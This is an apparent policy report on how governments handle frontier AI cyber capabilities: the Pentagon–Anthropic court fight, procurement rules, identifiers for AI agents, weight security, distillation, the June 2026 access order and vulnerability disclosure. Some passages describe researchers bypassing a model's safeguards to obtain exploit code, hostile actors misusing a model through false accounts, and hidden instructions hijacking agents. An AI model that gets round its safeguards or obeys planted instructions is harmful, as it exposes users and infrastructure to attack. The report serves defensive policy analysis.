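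Within weeks the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic briefed officials from several agencies on Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it.

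Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Treating it separately is partly reasonable, because a customer can trust a product for one job and not another, and searching code for flaws involves neither surveillance nor weapons. But it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A government should be especially reluctant to accept this kind of model from a suspected saboteur, because the model's searches can reveal where its software is weak.

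Hegseth's ban on contractors could also have weakened the Pentagon's defences. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and were launch members of Project Glasswing. If they had followed the ban literally, they could not have used Mythos Preview to repair products that the Pentagon relies on.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

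| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Who won | Anthropic, on 27 August | The Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

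In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures under review. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once it is running there. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust, based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin's order called the measures "illegal and baseless", though she added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

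In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" of financial loss to one company and was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals court's final ruling depended on how Anthropic builds Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design the model to refuse national security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s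 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The courts conflict partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In the Washington case, the majority relied on the words "otherwise manipulate" in the other law and read them to include merely arranging or controlling how a product works. But the courts also disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

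The majority is right that Anthropic can shape its next model and that a customer cannot read a model's restrictions from its weights. But every AI company can shape its next model, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. Those tests could miss a refusal that happens only in unusual situations. That risk is a good reason to keep the old model available until the new one has proved reliable, but it does little to justify banning the supplier.

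Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

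For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Civilian agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption. For example, a security company with both military and civilian customers may have to maintain two sets of tools.

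### Buying from a company that sets limits

The Pentagon had good reasons to want a supplier without such limits. Officers cannot stop during an operation to ask a company for permission. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. If he described the offer correctly, it was impractical.

The department could have resolved this by switching suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The dispute became so damaging because the government extended it to agencies and contractors that were not involved.

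A clearer contract might have prevented some of the trouble. It needs to distinguish a promise not to use a model in some way from training that makes the model refuse. Anthropic's military usage policy was only a promise, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Lawyers can negotiate a promise, but only testing can find out what a model refuses to do. A good contract would:

- list the prohibited uses and the kinds of request that the model is trained to refuse
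- settle any exceptions before an operation begins
- stop the supplier from changing a model in use without the agency's consent
- keep the service running for a fixed period, perhaps six months, after either side ends the agreement

The list should also be public where possible, because the two sides still describe the limits differently. In November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Lin found that Anthropic had been willing to drop everything except the two restrictions. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

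Which limits matter depends on the buyer. CISA could search a water company's software for flaws every day without either of Anthropic's restrictions applying. A safeguard that stops a model from writing exploits would hinder that work much more. Agencies should therefore judge a supplier by how its limits affect the work they want done.

The Washington ruling may also affect how other suppliers behave. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This claim is somewhat exaggerated, since the department must still find a security risk and conclude that milder measures would not work. But a company that openly builds a restriction into its product now has less protection. Some suppliers may accept any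 terms, and others may avoid military work. The worst result for the government would be if suppliers kept quiet about their models' limits, because officials would then discover those limits during an emergency.

Anthropic could afford to fight in court. It went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on government customers might have gone bankrupt before either court ruled.

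### Security rules for all the software agencies buy

CSIS wants the government to set a security baseline, a minimum standard that software must meet before an agency can buy it. Under CSIS's plan, the White House would ask members of Project Glasswing and other companies to draft the requirements with federal agencies. Six months after the government finalized them, the White House budget office would apply them to all software bought by federal agencies and contractors. The same companies would advise on updates and help agencies that need stricter protection.

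CSIS leaves the content of the rules to their drafters, but October's PHP flaws suggest three requirements. The rules could require suppliers to list every component in their products, so that agencies could tell within hours whether a new flaw affected them. The rules could also require suppliers to replace components that no longer receive support, and to issue patches for serious flaws by a fixed deadline.

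Companies like those in Glasswing know what the newest models can attack, so they should help write the standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should make the final choice and explain it publicly, because these companies also sell to the government.

NIST is developing control overlays for AI systems. A control is a security measure, such as limiting who can log in, and NIST keeps a general catalogue of them. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. For an AI agent that reads email, for example, the usual checks on incoming data would also have to look for hidden instructions. An agency can make an overlay binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

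Congress has given the Pentagon a similar task. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address dangers such as theft, tampering and training data that an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave, and the department must then write the requirements into its contracts. The framework protects the AI systems themselves, whereas CSIS's baseline would also cover ordinary software. A separate Senate bill would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

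According to MeriTalk, Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik thinks AI has brought "the end of the compliance era", because an organisation can follow every rule, install every patch and still lose to an attacker. Rubrik sells tools for recovering from attacks, so it would benefit if buyers accepted this argument. He is right that a security baseline cannot stop attacks that use unknown flaws. But many attackers use known ones, and a baseline could also require suppliers to make their products easy to restore.

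### Whether purchasing can replace regulation

A purchasing rule can take effect without a new law, and suppliers have an immediate reason to follow it. It also helps people outside government when suppliers sell them the same product. But it covers only some of the software that matters.

| Software | Would a federal purchasing rule reach it? |
|---|---|
| A widely used operating system | Yes, and other customers would benefit |
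| PHP or another free project | Only through companies that sell products containing it |
| Controllers for water plants | Only if federal agencies or their contractors buy the same models |
| Scheduling software sold only to private hospitals | No |
| A cheap foreign home router | Usually not |

The rule is therefore weakest for the small utilities and hospitals that most need help. The government could extend it by attaching the same conditions to grants, but many small operators don't get grants. A law could cover all of these products except perhaps the free projects, which may have no company behind them to regulate.

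Governments also have little leverage as buyers when a supplier doesn't need their business or when they depend on its products. Anthropic gave up its agreement, worth at most $100 million a year, over two restrictions. An agency that runs entirely on Microsoft products could hardly stop buying them because a patch was late. Smaller penalties, such as withholding part of a payment, would be more credible than a threat to stop buying.

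Meeting the baseline would take a larger share of small suppliers' sales. Suppose it costs every company $200,000 a year for testing and paperwork. That is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells the government $100 million of software a year, but 20% for one that sells $1 million. The smaller company would probably raise its prices or leave the market, and agencies would depend even more on a few large suppliers. Real costs would vary with a company's size, but much of the paperwork would be the same for every company.

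The government could pay for shared testing, accept one set of evidence at every agency, and give small suppliers more time to meet rules that do little for security. It shouldn't exempt them from fixing serious flaws, because attackers will exploit those flaws whatever the supplier's size. On balance, purchasing rules are a good way to start quickly and learn which requirements work. But they don't replace a law covering essential systems that federal agencies never buy, and a new administration could quickly drop them.

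### Identifiers for AI agents

Agencies could also require every AI agent on their networks to have an identifier, a unique name linked to a cryptographic key that lets other systems check that a request comes from that agent. A register would record who is responsible for the agent, which model it runs on and what it is allowed to do. Today an agent may run under an employee's account, which makes its actions hard to tell from that person's.

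Suppose an agency uses an agent to install patches. The identifier would make three kinds of control possible:

- **Permissions:** the agent can update web servers but cannot open personnel files. If it starts other agents, they cannot have more access than it has.
- **Logs:** every action carries the agent's name, so investigators can reconstruct what it did and who assigned the work.
- **Revocation:** staff can cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee who uses it.

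How quickly revocation works depends on how long each login lasts. If other systems check an agent's status only when its login expires, an agent taking one action a second could take up to 86,400 actions after being revoked on a 24-hour login, or 900 on a 15-minute one. The drawback of short logins is that all the agents stop if the service that renews logins fails.

A register would also help agencies change suppliers. When the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, contractors had already built it into products and services. An official with a complete register could list every agent that ran on Claude and decide which to replace first. The same list would help if someone discovered a dangerous fault in a model. The register would not cover tools that use a model without being agents, so agencies would still need an inventory of other software.

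Hidden instructions could make an agent with a valid identifier misuse its access, and an intruder's agent could steal a key or pose as a person. Agencies therefore need to combine identifiers with narrow permissions and with networks that reject any agent without an identifier. Their contracts should also require a common identifier format, because a different system from each supplier would tie agencies to the suppliers they already have.

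## Keeping the strongest models from adversaries

Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally capable model. An adversary can get a model's hacking ability in four ways. It can steal the weights and run the model on its own machines. It can collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them (distillation). It can open accounts under false names and use the model like any customer. Or it can build or download an equivalent model.

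| Route | Main countermeasure | What an adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Secure data centres and vetted staff | Distil the model, use it through a false account, or download another |
| Distillation | Detecting bulk collection, and limiting or altering the answers | Collect small sets of answers, steal the weights, or use the model directly in attacks |
| False accounts | Identity checks, safeguards that block dangerous requests, monitoring | Steal the weights, or download a model that nobody monitors |
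| Building or downloading an equivalent | Limits on advanced chips and rented computing | Download what is already public, or take the ability from an American model |

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that somebody will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers. These layers have to cover the different ways an adversary could get a model, because even several checks on customers' identities won't stop someone from stealing the model file.

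### Protecting the weights

A model's weights, also called parameters, are stored in very large files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A thief would need about 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold a model of that size in memory, and a state could easily afford them.

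A stolen model also lacks most of its maker's protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's two newest models in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and released Mythos 5 to a few trusted defenders with fewer safeguards. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a thief who took its weights would not get those programs and would have something close to Mythos 5.

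High-security data centres would make a model's weights hard to steal. The operator would encrypt the weights, give very few people access to them, require two people to approve any copy, and limit how much data can leave the building. Text takes up so little space that the operator could set a tight limit without slowing customers down. To illustrate with invented traffic figures, suppose a data centre sends its customers 400 gigabytes of answers a day and the operator caps outgoing traffic at 1% above that. A thief who used all 4 spare gigabytes each day would need 700 days to remove 2.8 terabytes of weights. On an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second, the theft would take less than 40 minutes.

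A cap does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Developers also sell their models through several cloud companies, and every data centre that holds a copy needs the same protection. These measures cost money and slow down researchers who move weights every day. They make sense for the few strongest models, and only until an equally good model is free to download.

Another proposal would have the NSA help developers by warning them about foreign intelligence operations, checking the design of their data centres and testing their defences by trying to break in, because it knows more than any company about how foreign spies steal secrets. According to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China*, American officials have also proposed sharing intelligence with AI companies about attempts to copy their models. But the NSA collects intelligence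 itself, and foreign customers may worry about what it would learn from inside an AI company. A written agreement that keeps NSA staff away from customers' data would reduce that worry, and the help would be almost as useful.

Export law does little to prevent theft, because a thief would ignore it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect. The rule could have stopped a company from placing weights in a badly protected data centre abroad.

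### Copying a model through its answers

Developers often distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but they can also distil a competitor's. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

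American complaints grew through 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies early in the year, and a White House memo followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers it in full. The agencies say the six companies have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used pools of false accounts and resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. MiniMax reportedly switched to collecting from a new Claude model within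 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies are less sure about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

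Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dates of one case support the second view. In the advisory, the agencies accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 came out on 9 June, was offline from 12 June to 1 July, and had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used it to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one. The agencies also accuse the company of copying older Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, which would have given it much more material.

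According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the advisory recommends that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts get, and share their findings with each other. Limiting how much each account can collect would achieve little. With a cap of a million tokens a day per account, collecting a billion in a month would take only 34 accounts, and SecureWorld mentions networks that ran tens of thousands at once. Developers therefore have to identify accounts that belong together from shared payment details or matching behaviour, though each company sees only part of the network. Even then, collecting as few as 5,000 answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, would hardly look different from a normal customer's use.

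Altering answers is more controversial because the agencies suggest doing it without telling the customer. A distiller who knew would switch accounts. But The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers and have no way to find out. This could be dangerous in security work, where a firm that checks hundreds of similar programs may look like a distiller, and a weakened answer could leave a flaw unfixed. For such customers, developers should openly slow or refuse the requests until they have checked who is asking.

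These defences seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. One source's explanation is weak evidence, since AI companies miss release dates for many reasons, but the delay is consistent with what the defences should cause.

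### Using a model through false accounts

Someone who wants to attack a hospital this week can use an existing model instead of training one. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used Anthropic's own model, Claude, by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. Identity checks let a company relax these rules for defenders it has vetted, but a foreign intelligence service can supply convincing documents or bribe a real customer.

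### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government made its most drastic attempt to control who uses a model on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, took effect immediately and cited national security without giving details.

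Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government had learned of their report. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, adds that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently played a part. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, officials also suspected that Chinese users could use American models to attack American infrastructure.

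Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The defenders who had just received Mythos 5 lost it too. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses lost access in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim under their contracts.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day, which is why some accounts say 19. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Citing the Commerce Secretary's letter, DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. Riegler and colleagues add that it would work on standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers'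 method more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming more often.

The available evidence suggests the order was an overreaction. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the tests. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

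A rule based on nationality was poorly suited to the problem, because an American criminal can bypass the safeguards just as well as a foreign one, and a foreign spy can buy access under an American name. The order removed the danger only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

It also stretched the law. According to Lawfare, Washington had used export controls on AI training chips before, but never on a model itself, and the government had not generally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that officials without a proper law have to improvise with tools made for other purposes. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process.

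Such a process would need a way to judge how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on what an attacker gains from the gap, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Riegler and colleagues explain that a finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result without much more time or expertise. On Anthropic's evidence, June's finding would score zero. That is unsurprising, since the company wrote the scale after the event, but the rule is sensible because blocking one model achieves nothing if a criminal can get the same help from another.

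At the White House's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations and released it widely two weeks later. A delay before release is much less harmful than a recall, because nobody loses a tool they already depend on. However, a request leaves no order to challenge in court. In August, De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had approved access under the government's informal process, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

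### Limiting chips and rented computing

Training an equivalent model takes a great deal of computing power, so the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have responded partly by renting such chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule on this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

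That limit hinders training models much more than using them. AgentFlow's search for browser flaws ran on only 192 processors. If those were H100s, a Chinese company could rent nearly four times as many without exceeding the limit.

The rule may affect training substantially. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule could also push Z.AI's delayed model into 2027. But three days before that report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

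AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* goes further, arguing that controls on American chips cannot solve the problem. It cites a Chinese model from June that was reportedly trained on Chinese chips and might equal Mythos on cybersecurity. If that model is GLM-5.2, UK AISI's tests do not support the comparison, because they found that it matched only older Claude models. The argument about chips is stronger, because American rules do much less to restrict chips that China makes itself.

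### How much time restriction buys

Restriction can be worthwhile even if it only works temporarily. A well-run repair took 87 days in the earlier example, so defenders could complete two rounds of such repairs if the new rules delayed a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview by six months. Just Security adds a military reason for restriction, to keep copied abilities from reaching China's armed forces and intelligence services.

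Critics argue that limits on American models achieve little once good open-weight models and tools are widely available. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the limits with America's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed because people could easily copy software. The comparison fits closed models less well than downloadable ones, because the developer keeps the weights and a competitor needs huge amounts of computing to train another model.

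The best evidence on how far open models had come is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI published on 23 July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for the Chrome component V8 that ran code of the attacker's choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
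| Completed attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, the V8 test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It made progress toward working exploits but never produced a complete one.

K3's lower success rate on the simulated network would not protect anyone for long, because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in ten succeeds, seven independent and unnoticed attempts would give a better than even chance of getting through, though K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Trying again does not help with a task the model cannot do at all, and K3 may not have been able to write a full exploit for a modern browser. Restricting the strongest closed models therefore delays attacks on well-protected software for longer than it delays attacks on a small company's badly defended network.

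K3 is more useful to attackers than the table suggests. The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker would therefore find a smaller gap between K3 and the public version of a closed model. Better tools could narrow the gap further. Riegler and colleagues cite a set of 89 computer tasks on which the same model completed between 20% and 80%, depending on the tools around it.

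A few months' delay is still worth having if it does not take models away from the people fixing software. The June order did not meet that condition because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders and had no effect on the open-weight models that attackers could download.

### Warning signs with agreed responses

Officials could respond faster if they decided in advance what to do when an adversary gets closer. Intelligence agencies would watch for particular signs, and each sign would have its own response. For example:

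| Sign | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Someone has copied a developer's weights | Treat the adversary as having the model; give defenders the unreleased version at once |
| An open-weight model writes full exploits for current browsers | Stop restricting American models that are no better; shorten deadlines for patches |
| A company evades limits on rented computing | Suspend the data centre's licence and investigate |
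| A named company keeps distilling after a warning | Impose a specific sanction |

The American government has come closest to this with distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft. The threat is too vague to be a trigger, because he did not say how much copying would count or what proof he would need. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. A clear American rule might change the behaviour of the more cautious developers.

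Fixed responses are risky because intelligence is often wrong or late, an adversary may keep its best model secret, and a company that knows the exact limit can stay just below it. Officials could keep some of the signs classified and require a second source before imposing sanctions. They need less certainty to help defenders, since patching early does little harm if the warning is false.

### Countries that depend on American models

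Most countries have no frontier developer, so an American order can take away a tool that their defenders use. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model three days after it. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. CEPA, a think tank, argues that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers.

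Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. Basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins, so Woodward and Rogoyski do not claim that losing this access would leave a country helpless. Losing it becomes more dangerous as attackers' models improve.

Assured access is the cheapest remedy. Britain could ask the United States to exempt allied governments and essential services from future orders, or at least to give them 30 days' notice. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI could not guarantee either, since an export order overrides it. But even a promise from Washington might not hold in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because the Americans could deny access to GPS.

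Joint testing gives Britain some influence. The assessment of Kimi K3 showed that AISI and CAISI can work together, and AISI has the larger budget. If American officials rely on British testers, they have a reason to keep giving them models and to listen to them before ordering a recall. But this influence is limited, as Britain had no say over the Fable 5 recall order even though AISI took part in the tests.

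Domestic models would give a country the most control, but hardly any country could afford to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if matching the leading models costs £1 billion today, matching those of three years from now would cost between £8 billion and £43 billion. Two countries also control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Several European countries could share the cost, though they would have to agree on who gets to use the model and for what.

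A more realistic aim is to run models on British computers without training them there. An American developer could place a copy of its weights in a secure British data centre, under an agreement that let the British government keep using it during a dispute. The American government could still block updates, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Britain would therefore have to offer security at least as good as the developer's own.

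The last fallback is an open-weight model. A government can host K3 on a few dozen processors, and nobody can switch off a copy it has downloaded. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 this way in July. K3 would find fewer flaws than Mythos 5, and its users would have to check it carefully before trusting it on sensitive networks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict releases of better versions, and Washington's rules on chips and distillation may slow them. If those rules work, America's allies will have a weaker fallback the next time Washington withdraws a model.

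## Whether governments should disclose flaws or keep them for their own use

For years the NSA used a flaw in Windows to break into other countries' computers without telling Microsoft. Someone stole the agency's exploit, called EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many users had not installed it. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks then used the exploit to spread and shut down hospitals, ports and factories around the world.

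Any agency that finds an unknown software flaw can report it to the maker or keep it for its own use. If the agency reports the flaw, everyone who installs the patch becomes safer, including the people the agency wants to spy on. If it keeps the flaw, it has a way into an adversary's systems, but hospitals in its own country may run the same software and stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

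### How the United States and Britain decide

The United States uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) explain in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* that the process determines whether the government tells a software maker about a flaw or temporarily uses the flaw for national security. They welcomed the White House's decision to publish the process's charter in November 2017.

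Under that charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have a few days to say whether it matters to them. A board tries to settle disagreements and votes if that fails. Its members come from the military, the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, and the board reconsiders each withheld flaw once a year. According to the intelligence director's office, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten that it had first considered in earlier years.

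Britain's GCHQ published a similar process in 2018. It also starts by presuming that disclosure is in the national interest. Officials then ask whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much an intelligence operation needs it and how much danger secrecy would create for British users. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, oversees the process. This is better than the American arrangement because the person in charge is responsible for protecting people from such flaws.

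The American process rests on presidential policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. Kenway and Garcia (2021) argued in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that it lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. Outsiders still cannot check whether the board favours disclosure, because they don't know how many flaws it withholds.

### What AI does to each factor

| Question in the American charter | Effect of AI |
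|---|---|
| How many people rely on the product? | Cheap attacks now reach small users whom attackers used to ignore |
| How likely are others to find the flaw? | Much more likely, if current models can find it |
| How much harm could it do? | Models can turn some minor flaws into serious ones |
| Will the maker fix it, and will users install the fix? | Models can write patches, but maintainers already have more reports than they can handle |
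| How useful is it for operations, and what are the alternatives? | Alternatives are easier to find |
| How would the decision affect relations with companies and allies? | Agencies need the goodwill of AI companies, whose other customers may run the flawed software |

Capable AI models most affect rediscovery, where someone else independently finds the same flaw. Before these models, rediscovery seems to have been slow. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of a collection of zero-days within a year. Their estimate left out people who found a flaw and kept it secret. Using a flaw also took skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites their finding that an expert needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit.

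Several cases from 2026 suggest that rediscovery has become much faster. In April the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people check out of an online shop without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his case and a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, whose finder agreed with the makers of Linux systems to keep it secret for five days. Other people published the same kind of flaw within hours. In its commentary for Federal News Network, *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), the security company Xint says it reproduced some of Mythos's best-known findings and found 12 more unknown flaws in the same code. Xint sells this kind of search, so it has a reason to advertise such results.

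Companies that find many flaws are shortening their disclosure deadlines because others are increasingly finding the same flaws. Anthropic said in November that it was seeing more of this rediscovery, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. From January 2027, it will normally give makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software, will reach the same 30-day limit in 2028. An intelligence agency can hardly count on keeping a flaw secret for a year if it is unlikely to stay private for 90 days while its maker prepares a patch.

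None of these sources gives a rate of rediscovery, but hypothetical rates show how much the rate matters. If others have a probability p of finding a flaw each month, the probability that they still haven't found it after n months is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Still unknown after 3 months | Still unknown after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (close to the RAND estimate) | 99% | 94% |
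| 5% (invented) | 86% | 54% |
| 30% (invented) | 34% | 1% |

If someone else has a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, the agency would have it to itself for about nine months of the year on average. At 30% a month, the agency would have it for about three months, and somebody else could be using it against the agency's own country for the rest of the year. The board's yearly review would then come far too late. Even with monthly reviews, there would be a 30% chance that someone had found the flaw since the last one. Weekly reviews would cut this to about 8%.

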